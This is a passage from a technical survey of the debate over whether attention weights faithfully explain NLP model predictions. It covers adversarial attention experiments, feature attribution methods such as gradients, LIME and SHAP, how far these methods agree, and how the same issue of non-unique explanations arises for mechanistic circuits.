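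| Dataset | λ | JSD | TVD | TVD at λ = 0 | Adversary's F1 | Base model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.831 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

The adversarial models' attention is far from the base model's, but their predictions differ from its predictions by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and their F1 scores are about the same. A model that only imitates the base model's predictions already differs from it by 0.008 to 0.032, so changing the attention added less than 0.01 on every dataset. This is the paper's best evidence for the side of Jain and Wallace, whom it criticizes. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, writing that the result "should provide pause" to anyone looking to attention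 for the one true, faithful interpretation of a model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter think Jain and Wallace exaggerated how much attention can change without changing the prediction. In their plots, Jain and Wallace's per-document search changes attention more, with less change in the prediction, than any trained adversary does. For a film review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search moved all the weight to one arbitrary token, while the trained adversary still gave several tokens more than 0.1 each. In a plain-language summary from 2020, they write that alternative weights exist but are "not necessarily as prevalent as others have claimed".

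The plots also show that how easily attention can be manipulated depends on the dataset. In most of the curves, predictions change only after attention has moved far, which means attention is easy to manipulate. On IMDB, an adversary with a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, still had an F1 of 0.888. On SST, attention could move almost any distance without affecting predictions. On Diabetes, F1 dropped to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, and the curve for the positive notes came close to the shape that favours attention, in which predictions change as soon as attention moves. Jain and Wallace had found the same exception with their own search.

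Even a steep curve can be read in two ways, as Jain and Wiegreffe do in their talk. The rise in prediction difference may show that attention is hard to manipulate. But the differences are small in absolute terms and attention varies a lot between seeds, which counts against using it as a faithful explanation.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated the adversarial experiment in two versions. They froze the base model's trained parameters and optimised for different attention in one, and trained an entirely new model in the other. Both reached a JSD of 0.67 on IMDB, but accuracy fell to 0.76 in the frozen version and stayed at the base model's 0.90 in the new one. Results on 20 Newsgroups were similar, with accuracies of 0.78 and 0.91. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that the parts of a model depend on each other. The results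 also suggest, as Meister and colleagues interpret them, that the new encoder moves information to the positions where the adversary attends, which would explain how it can attend to other words and still predict well.

That would explain why the adversary's weights fail as guides. If the encoder has copied the negative meaning of "waste" into its representation of "was", an adversary that attends to "was" can still make the same prediction, but the word-level network receives only the word "was" and learns nothing from it. The adversary's heatmap is then misleading about which words matter, because its prediction still depends on "waste".

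Unlike the adversaries in the table above, those used as guides all had λ = 0.001, which pushes attention further away. On Diabetes, that adversary was itself a worse model than the base model, with an F1 of 0.690, which partly explains its poor result as a guide. The IMDB comparison is cleaner because the adversary's F1 of 0.905 was as good as the base model's, yet its weights brought the word-level network to an F1 of only 0.700.

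Researchers disagree about what the trained adversaries show. Jacovi and Goldberg present them as counterexamples to the faithfulness of attention, on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions must reason the same way. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, reply that an adversary trained for a different objective is no longer the standard model, so its attention can't show whether the standard model's attention is faithful. If the adversary's encoder moves information around, Madsen and colleagues have the better argument, because the two models work differently internally. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may be an explanation without being the only one.

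### From a useful guide to an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from the guide test that attention weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". This is a reasonable summary of the result, but a faithful explanation has to be about a particular model. The word-level network's F1 measures how well it predicts the true labels, and weights improve its predictions if they pick out words relevant to the task. For "A dull film", the test supports the claim that "dull" indicates a bad review, but it does not directly test whether the LSTM's prediction depended on "dull".

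A person who had never seen the LSTM could still highlight passages that help train a network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 600 film reviews and found that passages highlighted by human readers raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Those highlights contain no information about how any network works internally.

Conversely, an LSTM can put its attention weight on a relevant word but use information from other words, because the encoder mixes them. The weight on "dull", for example, would still be an excellent guide for a network that processes each word separately, but the heatmap would misrepresent what the LSTM used.

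The weights may also reveal the label. The LSTM processes the whole document before it computes them, and the word-level network receives them at test time too. In an extreme case, an LSTM might attend to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. If different words tend to begin and end reviews, another network could learn to predict the label from the attention pattern without using the words' meaning.

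Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed that training can produce attention weights that carry information about the prediction. They added the same four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review and restricted attention to these and the first five words, although the component that computed the weights had access to the whole review. The model put 68% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and 93% on the other three tokens for negative ones. The pretrained vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the opposite holds for the other three, so the model could encode its prediction in how it divided attention among them.

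Bai and colleagues' setting was artificial. Their model could attend to so few real words that it was nearly forced to use the extra tokens, whereas an ordinary classifier can attend to every word in the review. They also measured the attention on the training data. The IMDB adversary was accurate but its weights were poor guides, so an accurate model's weights do not automatically reveal the label. Bai and colleagues' experiment shows that useful weights can fall on meaningless words, but not that this happened in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test.

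Pruthi and colleagues designed a test that avoids the leak. A student network learns to predict the outputs of a teacher network and sees the teacher's explanations only during training. The teacher was BERT, a transformer, trained on IMDB reviews, and each explanation consisted of the 10% of tokens that a method ranked highest. To check the design, they included a fake explanation that revealed the label by marking the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one.

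| Explanation seen in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student without attention, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| Fake, gives away the label | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| Integrated gradients (a gradient-based method) | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 88.3% |

Attention helped both students, including one with no attention layer, so the benefit does not come only from making one attention layer copy another. Leaked labels are therefore unlikely to account for all of attention's usefulness. The test also measures faithfulness more closely than the word-level network did, because the student has to match the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes. But the teacher was right 93.5% of the time, so a method that simply marked words expressing sentiment would also help a good deal.

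Pruthi and colleagues tested the same idea on 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and then guessed the model's output on 20 reviews without them. Those who had seen attention explanations guessed correctly 69% of the time, and those who had seen randomly chosen words 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Attention therefore did not measurably help people learn from 40 examples, although it helps networks that learn from thousands.

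The guide test therefore supports the conclusion that learned attention often marks words that matter for the task, while most of the adversaries' attention does not. This is a more limited conclusion than the title *Attention is not not Explanation* might suggest. The result is also some evidence about the LSTM, because the attention weights, unlike a human's highlighting, are part of the LSTM's own computation. But a faithful explanation would also require showing that the prediction depended on the marked words.

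### What Jain and Wiegreffe concluded in 2023

Four years after the exchange, Jain and Wiegreffe gave a joint talk on what remained of the dispute. They said they had both been looking for faithful explanations of individual predictions, and that both papers' search methods had found adversarial attention, with varying success. They also agreed that the answer depends on the dataset and the model, and that different valid experiments can lead to different views of how useful a model's internals are.

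They agree that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that no single answer fits every case. In the experiments described here, positive diabetes notes come closest to meeting such conditions. The task needs attention, learned weights are far better guides than uniform ones, and both the per-document search and the trained adversary had trouble moving the weights without changing the prediction. Madsen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task when they repeatedly masked the most attended words and retrained the model. On a scale where 0% means no better than masking random words, attention scored 66.5% on Diabetes, 29.8% on IMDB, 15.7% on SST and 7.6% on Anemia.

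Jain and Wiegreffe also stressed that nobody has a ground truth for faithfulness, so researchers have to persuade their audience that the properties they test for are meaningful, and have to evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility. Because attention is easy to compute and its heatmaps are satisfying to look at, the two warned against careless analogies between machines and human behaviour. They had already worked together on a different approach that builds faithfulness into the model by using attention to select part of the text and then classifying from that part.

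Their view of current practice was more sceptical than either 2019 title. The field had moved from tasks like sentiment classification to harder ones such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and they considered attention "no longer very useful" for explaining individual predictions. They still thought it important for working out the general mechanisms inside transformers.

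## The case for using other methods instead of attention

Jain and Wallace judged attention weights by comparing them with gradients and with the effects of deleting words. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) find this ironic and ask why researchers wouldn't use those measures directly.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) complain that papers often leave unclear what an attention map is for and who will read it. From how researchers use the maps, they infer that the goal is usually to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the reader is usually a developer of the model. A developer needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one, because the model may not work the way people expect. For this goal and reader, they write, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention".

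The main argument for using other methods is that an attention weight describes a single step of the computation, and the encoder may have mixed information from different words before that step. In the mixed version of "A dull film", for example, "film" had a quarter of the attention, but deleting it hardly changed the prediction. Feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, typically account for the whole path from the word vectors to the output.

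Proponents of other methods consider convenience a weak reason to use attention. Reading the attention weights takes one forward pass. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, but this takes only one line of code and little compute. The table describes the methods that matter most for the rest of the argument.

| Method | How it scores a word |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes as the word's vector changes |
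| Gradient × input | The dot product of that gradient with the word's vector |
| Integrated gradients | The same idea, with the gradient averaged along a straight path from a blank input to the real one |
| DeepLIFT | Compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input, and passes the differences back to the words |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words |
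| Occlusion | The change in the output when the word's vector becomes zero |
| LIME | Removes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs |
| SHAP | Approximates the word's average effect when it joins different sets of the other words |

Bastings and Filippova also cite Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), who found in machine translation experiments that saliency methods matched source words with their translations better than attention did.

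Bastings and Filippova qualify their position. They do not endorse any particular method, and they consider the role of attention inside a network a good research topic. They also accept that attention may suit other readers and goals, such as helping people do a task faster. And they concede that one score per word explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense, since the scores can't show how a deep network combined the words.

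### An argument from the philosophy of causation

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reject attention on different grounds. They assume the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. The evidence has to come from surgical interventions, in which an experimenter changes one variable and holds the other relevant ones fixed. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, testing the direct link means changing A while holding B fixed.

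Grimsley and colleagues argue that Jain and Wallace's experiments, which change the attention weights and watch the output, are not surgical interventions. Attention is only the last stage of a larger system, and the variables that connect a word to its weight lie in earlier layers, which the experiments do not control. Without surgical interventions, they argue, nobody can establish a causal link between attention and the output, so attention weights alone cannot explain a prediction causally. They extend this conclusion to deep networks in general, and dismiss apparently causal stories about them as "causal fake news". They still allow non-causal explanations, such as those that derive a system's behaviour from its mathematical structure.

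The claim that the interventions are not surgical is doubtful, because a researcher can hold any part of a network's computation exactly fixed. Swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" by hand left every hidden state and every parameter of the output layer unchanged. The swap shows how the weights affect the output, but Grimsley and colleagues have a point that it does not show how the word "dull" affects the output, because the word also acts through the encoder.

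But their argument gives no reason to prefer feature attribution. The effect of deleting a word also reaches the output only through many layers of interdependent variables. If that rules out causal claims about attention, it rules them out for deletion and gradients too.

### What the weights leave out

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares attention mathematically with gradients and LIME. It derives what gradients and LIME compute for a transformer classifier with a single layer of attention heads, which is small enough to analyse.

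Each token's vector eₜ combines a vector for the word with one for its position. In each head, a matrix K turns eₜ into a key and a matrix V turns it into a value vector vₜ. The head scores every key against one query Q, which belongs to a marker token that stands for the whole text. With m for the number of components in a key, the score is

sₜ = (Q · Keₜ) / √m

Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights aₜ, and the head's output is

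f = Σₜ aₜuₜ, where uₜ = θ · vₜ

As before, θ denotes the parameters of the output layer, and uₜ is the token score. The model averages f over its heads and classifies a review as positive if the average is above zero.

The attention weights depend on Q and K, while the token scores depend on θ and V. Reversing the sign of θ would therefore turn every positive prediction about a review into a negative one without changing the attention weights, so the weights alone cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

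The gradient does contain this information. For one head, Lopardo and colleagues' expression simplifies to

∂f/∂eₜ = aₜVᵀθ + aₜ(uₜ − f)KᵀQ/√m

The part with V is the effect of changing the token's value vector while the attention stays fixed. The part with K is the effect of changing how much attention the token receives, and more attention raises the output only if the token's score is above the current average, f. Both parts have aₜ as a factor, so gradients and attention should correlate to some extent, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

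Taking the dot product with eₜ gives the gradient × input score:

aₜuₜ + aₜsₜ(uₜ − f)

LIME replaces random sets of words with a marker for an unknown word. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that its score for a word is approximately proportional to

aₜuₜ − a′ₜu′ₜ

averaged over the heads, where a′ₜ and u′ₜ are the attention weight and token score that the marker would have in the same position. (The constant of proportionality is the same for every word.) LIME thus compares what the word contributes with what a blank would contribute. If a word has a token score of zero, and so does the marker, LIME gives it a score near zero however much attention it receives.

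Suppose a model with one attention head assigns attention scores of ln 2, 0 and ln 2 to the words of the review "charming but dull". The last column shows how much each word raises or lowers the output compared with a neutral marker in its place, whose attention score and token score are both zero.

| Token | Attention aₜ | Token score uₜ | Contribution aₜuₜ | Gradient × input | Effect on the output |
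|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.1 |
| but | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 | −1.92 | −1.4 |

The output is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the model classifies the review as negative. An attention map would colour "charming" and "dull" equally, and a reader would have to guess from the meanings of the words which one pushed the prediction down. The other columns show that "dull" did, and that it had a larger effect than "charming". "But" has no effect, although it receives a fifth of the attention.

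Attention weights can't be negative, so a map of them doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the prediction. Multiplying each weight by its token score could add that direction, much as Choi and colleagues did for medical codes in 2016. This calculation uses θ and V, so it is already a simple form of feature attribution. Some alternatives to attention don't show direction either. Researchers often reduce a word's gradient to its length, which can't be negative, and Jain and Wallace ignored the sign of their gradients.

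A model with several heads also has no single attention map to repair. The two usual ways of combining heads, taking each token's mean weight or its maximum, can rank the tokens differently. Suppose one head gives three tokens the weights 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The means are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the first token ranks highest. The maxima are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45, so the second token ranks highest, and the weights no longer sum to 1.

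In one of Lopardo and colleagues' examples, both the mean and the maximum of the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, but no other method did. Every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that its contribution was negative.

Their model has no residual connections and no layers after attention except the linear output, so the formulas do not carry over to full transformers. As a check, they trained a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer on IMDB reviews and compared LIME's scores with the mean attention in the first layer. For one negative review, the correlation was −0.42, but it rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. Attention therefore tracked the size of the effects fairly well but missed their direction, although a single review is weak evidence.

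### Disagreement among the alternatives

The case for feature attribution would be stronger if the methods produced the same explanations. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested for agreement by comparing attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP (based on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (based on DeepLIFT).

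They used the bidirectional LSTM from Jain and Wallace's experiments and DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they combined the layers by attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' grids of weights together to estimate how much each input token contributes to the final layer. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of single texts (SST-2 and IMDB) and comparing pairs of texts to decide whether one sentence implies another (MNLI and SNLI) or whether two questions are duplicates (Quora). For each task, they trained three models of each kind with different random seeds, explained 500 test examples per model, and averaged Kendall's τ for each pair of methods.

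| Methods compared | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
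| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Across all five datasets, attention's correlation with any other method never exceeded 0.32. But on DistilBERT, the other methods' correlations with each other were no higher, except where one method is built on another. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18. A low correlation with LIME therefore can't discredit attention without also discrediting DeepLIFT.

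Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop using rank correlation with other methods as a test of attention. They add that methods can have a low correlation even when they highlight similar words. For one SST-2 sentence, nearly every method highlighted "technically", yet the average rank correlation (τ) was 0.01. (Pearson correlation gave similar overall results.) They also question whether a single ideal ranking of words exists. When two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is hard to say which word matters more.

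Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. If a model's output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2, the gradients are 3 and 1 but the gradient × input scores are 0 and 2. The output is more sensitive to x₁, but all of its value comes from x₂. Bastings and Filippova call the gradient a measure of sensitivity and gradient × input a measure of saliency.

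*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on neural networks that plan vehicle routes. The three methods were almost equally good at finding inputs that changed the network's decision when disturbed, with the shares of decisions changed within 0.02 of each other. Yet they emphasised different kinds of input.

The reply is weaker for the models that started the dispute. On IMDB with the LSTM, LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed with one another at 0.59 to 0.73, even though LIME works by removing words and the other two work from inside the network. Attention agreed with them at only 0.20 to 0.25. The pattern is the same on SST-2. Because attention differs here from methods that largely agree with one another, Jain and Wallace's low correlations are still some evidence against it. They are not evidence against it on pairs of texts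 or on the transformer, where the other methods do not agree with one another.

Disagreement may also depend on how clear the case is. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from five methods, including one that multiplies attention by gradients. The methods agreed strongly on well-defined disease categories. They agreed much less on ambiguous ones, where the model was also less accurate and a user would therefore most need an explanation.

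Neely and colleagues advise trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the intended use, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. The human check alone would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly test each method by removing or masking the inputs it ranks highly and measuring how the model's output changes. Attention on its own usually does worse than the alternatives. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports notably weaker results on text classification for purely attention-based methods than for SHAP and gradient-based ones.

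Studies of image classifiers also support using other methods. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), attention rollout scored 0.27 for faithfulness on ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.34 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.38 for the paper's own method, which separates evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout maps were very stable but almost flat, and their correlation with the effects of changing the image was −0.02.

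The gap is less clear for large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested raw attention from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Every method kept or removed the same expected share of the words, because earlier scores had rewarded methods that kept more. Higher scores are better in both tests.

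| Test | Attention | Gradient × input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the high-scoring words, one model | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Keep the high-scoring words, the other model | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Remove the high-scoring words, one model | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Remove the high-scoring words, the other model | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Attention was about as good as gradient × input at finding words that were enough to preserve the output. When Huang and Chan removed the high-scoring words instead, attention did no better than random scores, but gradient × input clearly beat random scores on only one of the two models.

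According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models because they assign far too much influence to the first tokens of a text. In one example, this obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". A developer who follows Bastings and Filippova's advice still has to check that the chosen method works on their model.

Attention weights can also be used as inputs to an attribution method. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that some heads are much more useful for this than others. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the match report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated passages. Averaging all the heads obscures the useful ones, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned a coefficient for each head instead. They removed random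 parts of many training texts, recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed, and fitted the coefficients to predict those changes. On new texts, the weighted combination of heads performed as well as methods that run many removals for every example, with far less computation.

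## Whether a second explanation discredits the first

The case for gradients and other attribution methods does not depend on how many explanations a prediction can have. Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative attention weights does. Applied to the review that calls a film "a waste of time", it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation identifies what the prediction depended on.
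2. Two different attention maps, one highlighting "waste" and the other "was", fit the same prediction.
3. The two maps cannot both be right.
4. So neither map can be trusted.

A second attention map that fits the same prediction doesn't by itself discredit the first. Even if the two maps can't both be right, one of them may be, and a reader has reason to distrust both only if nothing favours either. Jain and Wallace call the alternative weights "equally plausible" as explanations, which would meet this condition. Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree because the model computed only the original weights.

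### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

The first premise is true by definition for faithful explanations, but Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that not everyone wants those. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of a decision that need not be faithful, and Mark Riedl, who compares it to the stories people invent to justify their actions. Under these definitions, a second explanation does not discredit the first, because both can be convincing. The way to evaluate such explanations is to ask people whether they find them convincing.

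This defence gives up a lot, since both sides of the 2019 exchange wanted faithful explanations.

In their other reply, which doesn't give up faithfulness, Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another one does not make the original false or meaningless. But they accept that demanding exclusivity is fair if the aim is to understand the whole model. They write that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention does not show how it gets from inputs to outputs. They trained adversaries for this reason.

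The concession goes slightly further than the evidence supports. A trained model produces only one set of weights for each text. The adversarial models show that another model with the same architecture can learn to attend elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to learn how such models work in general from one attention map, but less clearly a problem for someone asking about a single prediction by a single model.

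### Two words that each suffice

The third premise fails for some texts. One is the three-token example from the discussion of why alternatives exist, with the tokens "charming", "witty" and "film". Their token scores (the output layer's values for each word) are 2, 2 and 0, and their attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The encoder doesn't mix the words, and the model classifies a review as positive if the probability is above 0.5. When we delete a word, the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining words in proportion to their existing weights.

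| Words left in the review | Attention weights | Output score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming, witty, film | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| charming, film | 0.89, 0.11 | 1.78 | 0.86 |
| witty, film | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| film | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Either "charming" or "witty" alone is enough for a positive verdict. An explanation is sufficient if the words it names are enough for the verdict, and exhaustive if it leaves out no other words that would also be enough. A map that highlights only "charming" and a map that highlights only "witty" are both sufficient but not exhaustive, so each is right as a claim about what would be enough.

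Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures from 2019 that separate these properties. One keeps only the highly ranked words and checks whether the output stays the same, and the other removes them and checks whether it changes. "Charming" passes the first test but fails the second, because the model still gives a probability of 0.73 without it. The two compliments together pass both. This may partly explain why attention did better on the first kind of test in Huang and Chan's experiments with large language models.

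Jain and Wallace note that their search may be finding other plausible explanations, in which case attention would provide "sufficient, but not exhaustive, rationales", and that this may be acceptable in some settings and a problem in others. A clerk who needs one passage to justify a diabetes code can use any sufficient passage, but an auditor checking whether a hiring model relies on gender needs all of the evidence. If a CV contains both "she" and "women's chess club", and the attention map highlights only "she", the auditor might delete that word and wrongly assume that the problem is gone.

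Jain and Wallace maintain that when several plausible explanations exist, the model should highlight all of them, although they allow that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. Ordinary training does little to encourage this. In the example, any division of the 0.9 attention weight between "charming" and "witty" gives an output score of 1.8, so an even split that highlights both words is no better for this prediction than a lopsided one.

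In the case of "waste" and "was", however, the position of "was" may support the prediction only because the encoder copied information there. If so, a map that highlights "was" is wrong about which word matters, and the third premise holds.

In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe recall Jain's reply to the idea that attention is one explanation among several. Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. In the example of the charming and witty film, it does. "Charming" contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the output score and "witty" only 0.2. Swapping their weights would leave the score at 1.8, but the new map would be wrong about how this model reached that score. Two maps can therefore both correctly show which words would be enough for the prediction, even though only one shows which word the model mainly used.

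Attention can answer Jain's question here because the encoder, unlike an LSTM, keeps the words apart and both compliments have the same token score.

### Three kinds of alternative map

The second premise, that different attention maps fit the same prediction, can mean three things, and the debate often runs them together.

| What produces the other map | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
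| Someone sets different weights by hand in one trained model | The output layer gives nearly the same result for these hidden states with other weights | That the model would ever attend this way, or that the newly highlighted words are evidence |
| Someone trains another model that is about as accurate | The data and the training method don't settle which words receive attention | That either map is wrong about its own model |
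| Someone summarises the same model's attention differently | The map depends on the choice of summary | That the model computed anything different |

Setting the weights by hand most closely matches the premise because everything else stays fixed. The new map is a weak alternative explanation because it doesn't describe anything the model did, but the experiment still tests whether the prediction depends on the weights. In the example, moving 0.7 of the weight from "charming" to "witty" changes nothing, while moving it to "film" lowers the probability from 0.86 to 0.60. The prediction depended on the model attending to some compliment, but not on which one. If the weights could move to any word without affecting the output, the original map would be a poor explanation even if no other map were better.

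When the two explanations come from separately trained models, whether the second discredits the first depends largely on how closely the models match. Two models that are each 90% accurate on a two-label task can disagree on up to 20% of the texts, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that they work alike. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries matched the base model much more closely, but an adversary's map may still be a faithful map of a different model. The variation matters more to a researcher who reads one model's map to learn about the task, such as which words indicate diabetes, because another training run will probably highlight other words.

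The choice of summary matters mainly for transformers. Jain and Wiegreffe count about 160,000 attention patterns for a LLaMA language model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer when it reads 100 tokens. They note that a common shortcut for BERT is to keep only the final layer's attention from the marker token that represents the whole text, combined over the heads. Bibal and colleagues describe two other summaries. Effective attention, which Brunner and colleagues introduced, keeps only the part of the weights that affects the output. Attention flow processes the weights further, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) showed that the resulting values, unlike raw attention weights, are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors.

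For the charming and witty film, moving weight between the two compliments doesn't affect the output, so effective attention averages their weights and gives each 0.45. The result is the same if we start from the map with the two weights swapped. Effective attention therefore gives a single set of weights and highlights both explanations, as Jain and Wallace wanted. But it no longer shows that the model relied mainly on "charming", which Jain asked for in the rejoinder. The raw and effective weights don't contradict each other, because the raw weights are the ones the model used and the effective weights are the part of them that can affect the output.

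### Whether the same output means the same reasoning

Concluding from a second attention map that the first is unfaithful requires an assumption about how a model's outputs relate to its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests that researchers use. They present these as the field's working assumptions and leave it to later work to determine whether they are true.

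Their reading of the trained adversaries as counterexamples relies on the model assumption, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Exceptions are easy to find. Suppose "charming" and "witty" always appear together in a set of reviews. A program that looks only for "charming" will then make the same predictions as one that looks only for "witty", but a perfectly faithful method should explain them differently.

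The prediction assumption holds that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a method is unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace here because they sought different explanations of the same decision. The fit is loose because reading off a model's attention weights always gives the same map for the same review. The alternative map comes from Jain and Wallace's search, not from the method under test.

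Heatmaps in general depend on the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Here the contributions are not independent, because deleting "witty" lowers the probability by only 0.003 when "charming" is present but by 0.23 without it. No single number for "witty" can represent both effects, whether it comes from attention, gradients or deletion.

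Jacovi and Goldberg also object to how researchers use these assumptions. An explanation loses information because it simplifies what the model did, so anyone who looks will find inputs on which a given method fails. They consider it unproductive to keep using such counterexamples to prove methods unfaithful, and propose measuring how faithful a method is, either for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input.

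Jain and Wallace suggest using the search for alternative weights to measure how reliable an attention map is. A hospital could then use the maps for positive diabetes notes, where the weights were hard to change without changing the prediction, and ignore them for other notes. The hospital would still need to check separately that the highlighted positions represent the words printed there.

### Circuits have the same problem

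Other kinds of explanation can also be non-unique. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks, often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a small part of the network that can reproduce it. Circuits are a more demanding kind of explanation than heatmaps because researchers test them by intervening on the network's components, but more than one circuit can still explain the same behaviour.

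In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem, and preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out.

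Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different internal computations. By this definition, attention maps from two separately trained models are compatible because they explain different models, and raw and effective attention are compatible because they simplify the network differently. A map with weights set by hand does conflict with the model's own map, but it is a serious alternative only if an explanation just has to reproduce the prediction. If an explanation must also use the weights the model computed, only the model's own map qualifies.

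Larger models have several circuits too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They found two circuits that each used less than 4% of the model's connections and got every example right. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of those that appeared in either. The search penalised overlap, much as Jain and Wallace's search rewarded distance, but twenty searches without the penalty, from different random starting points, also found different circuits. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one of those circuits, only 20 appeared in all of them.

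Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task. Their results also show that this redundancy has limits. Removing any one of three connections from the full model hardly affected its accuracy, but removing any two cut it from 100% to about 31%.

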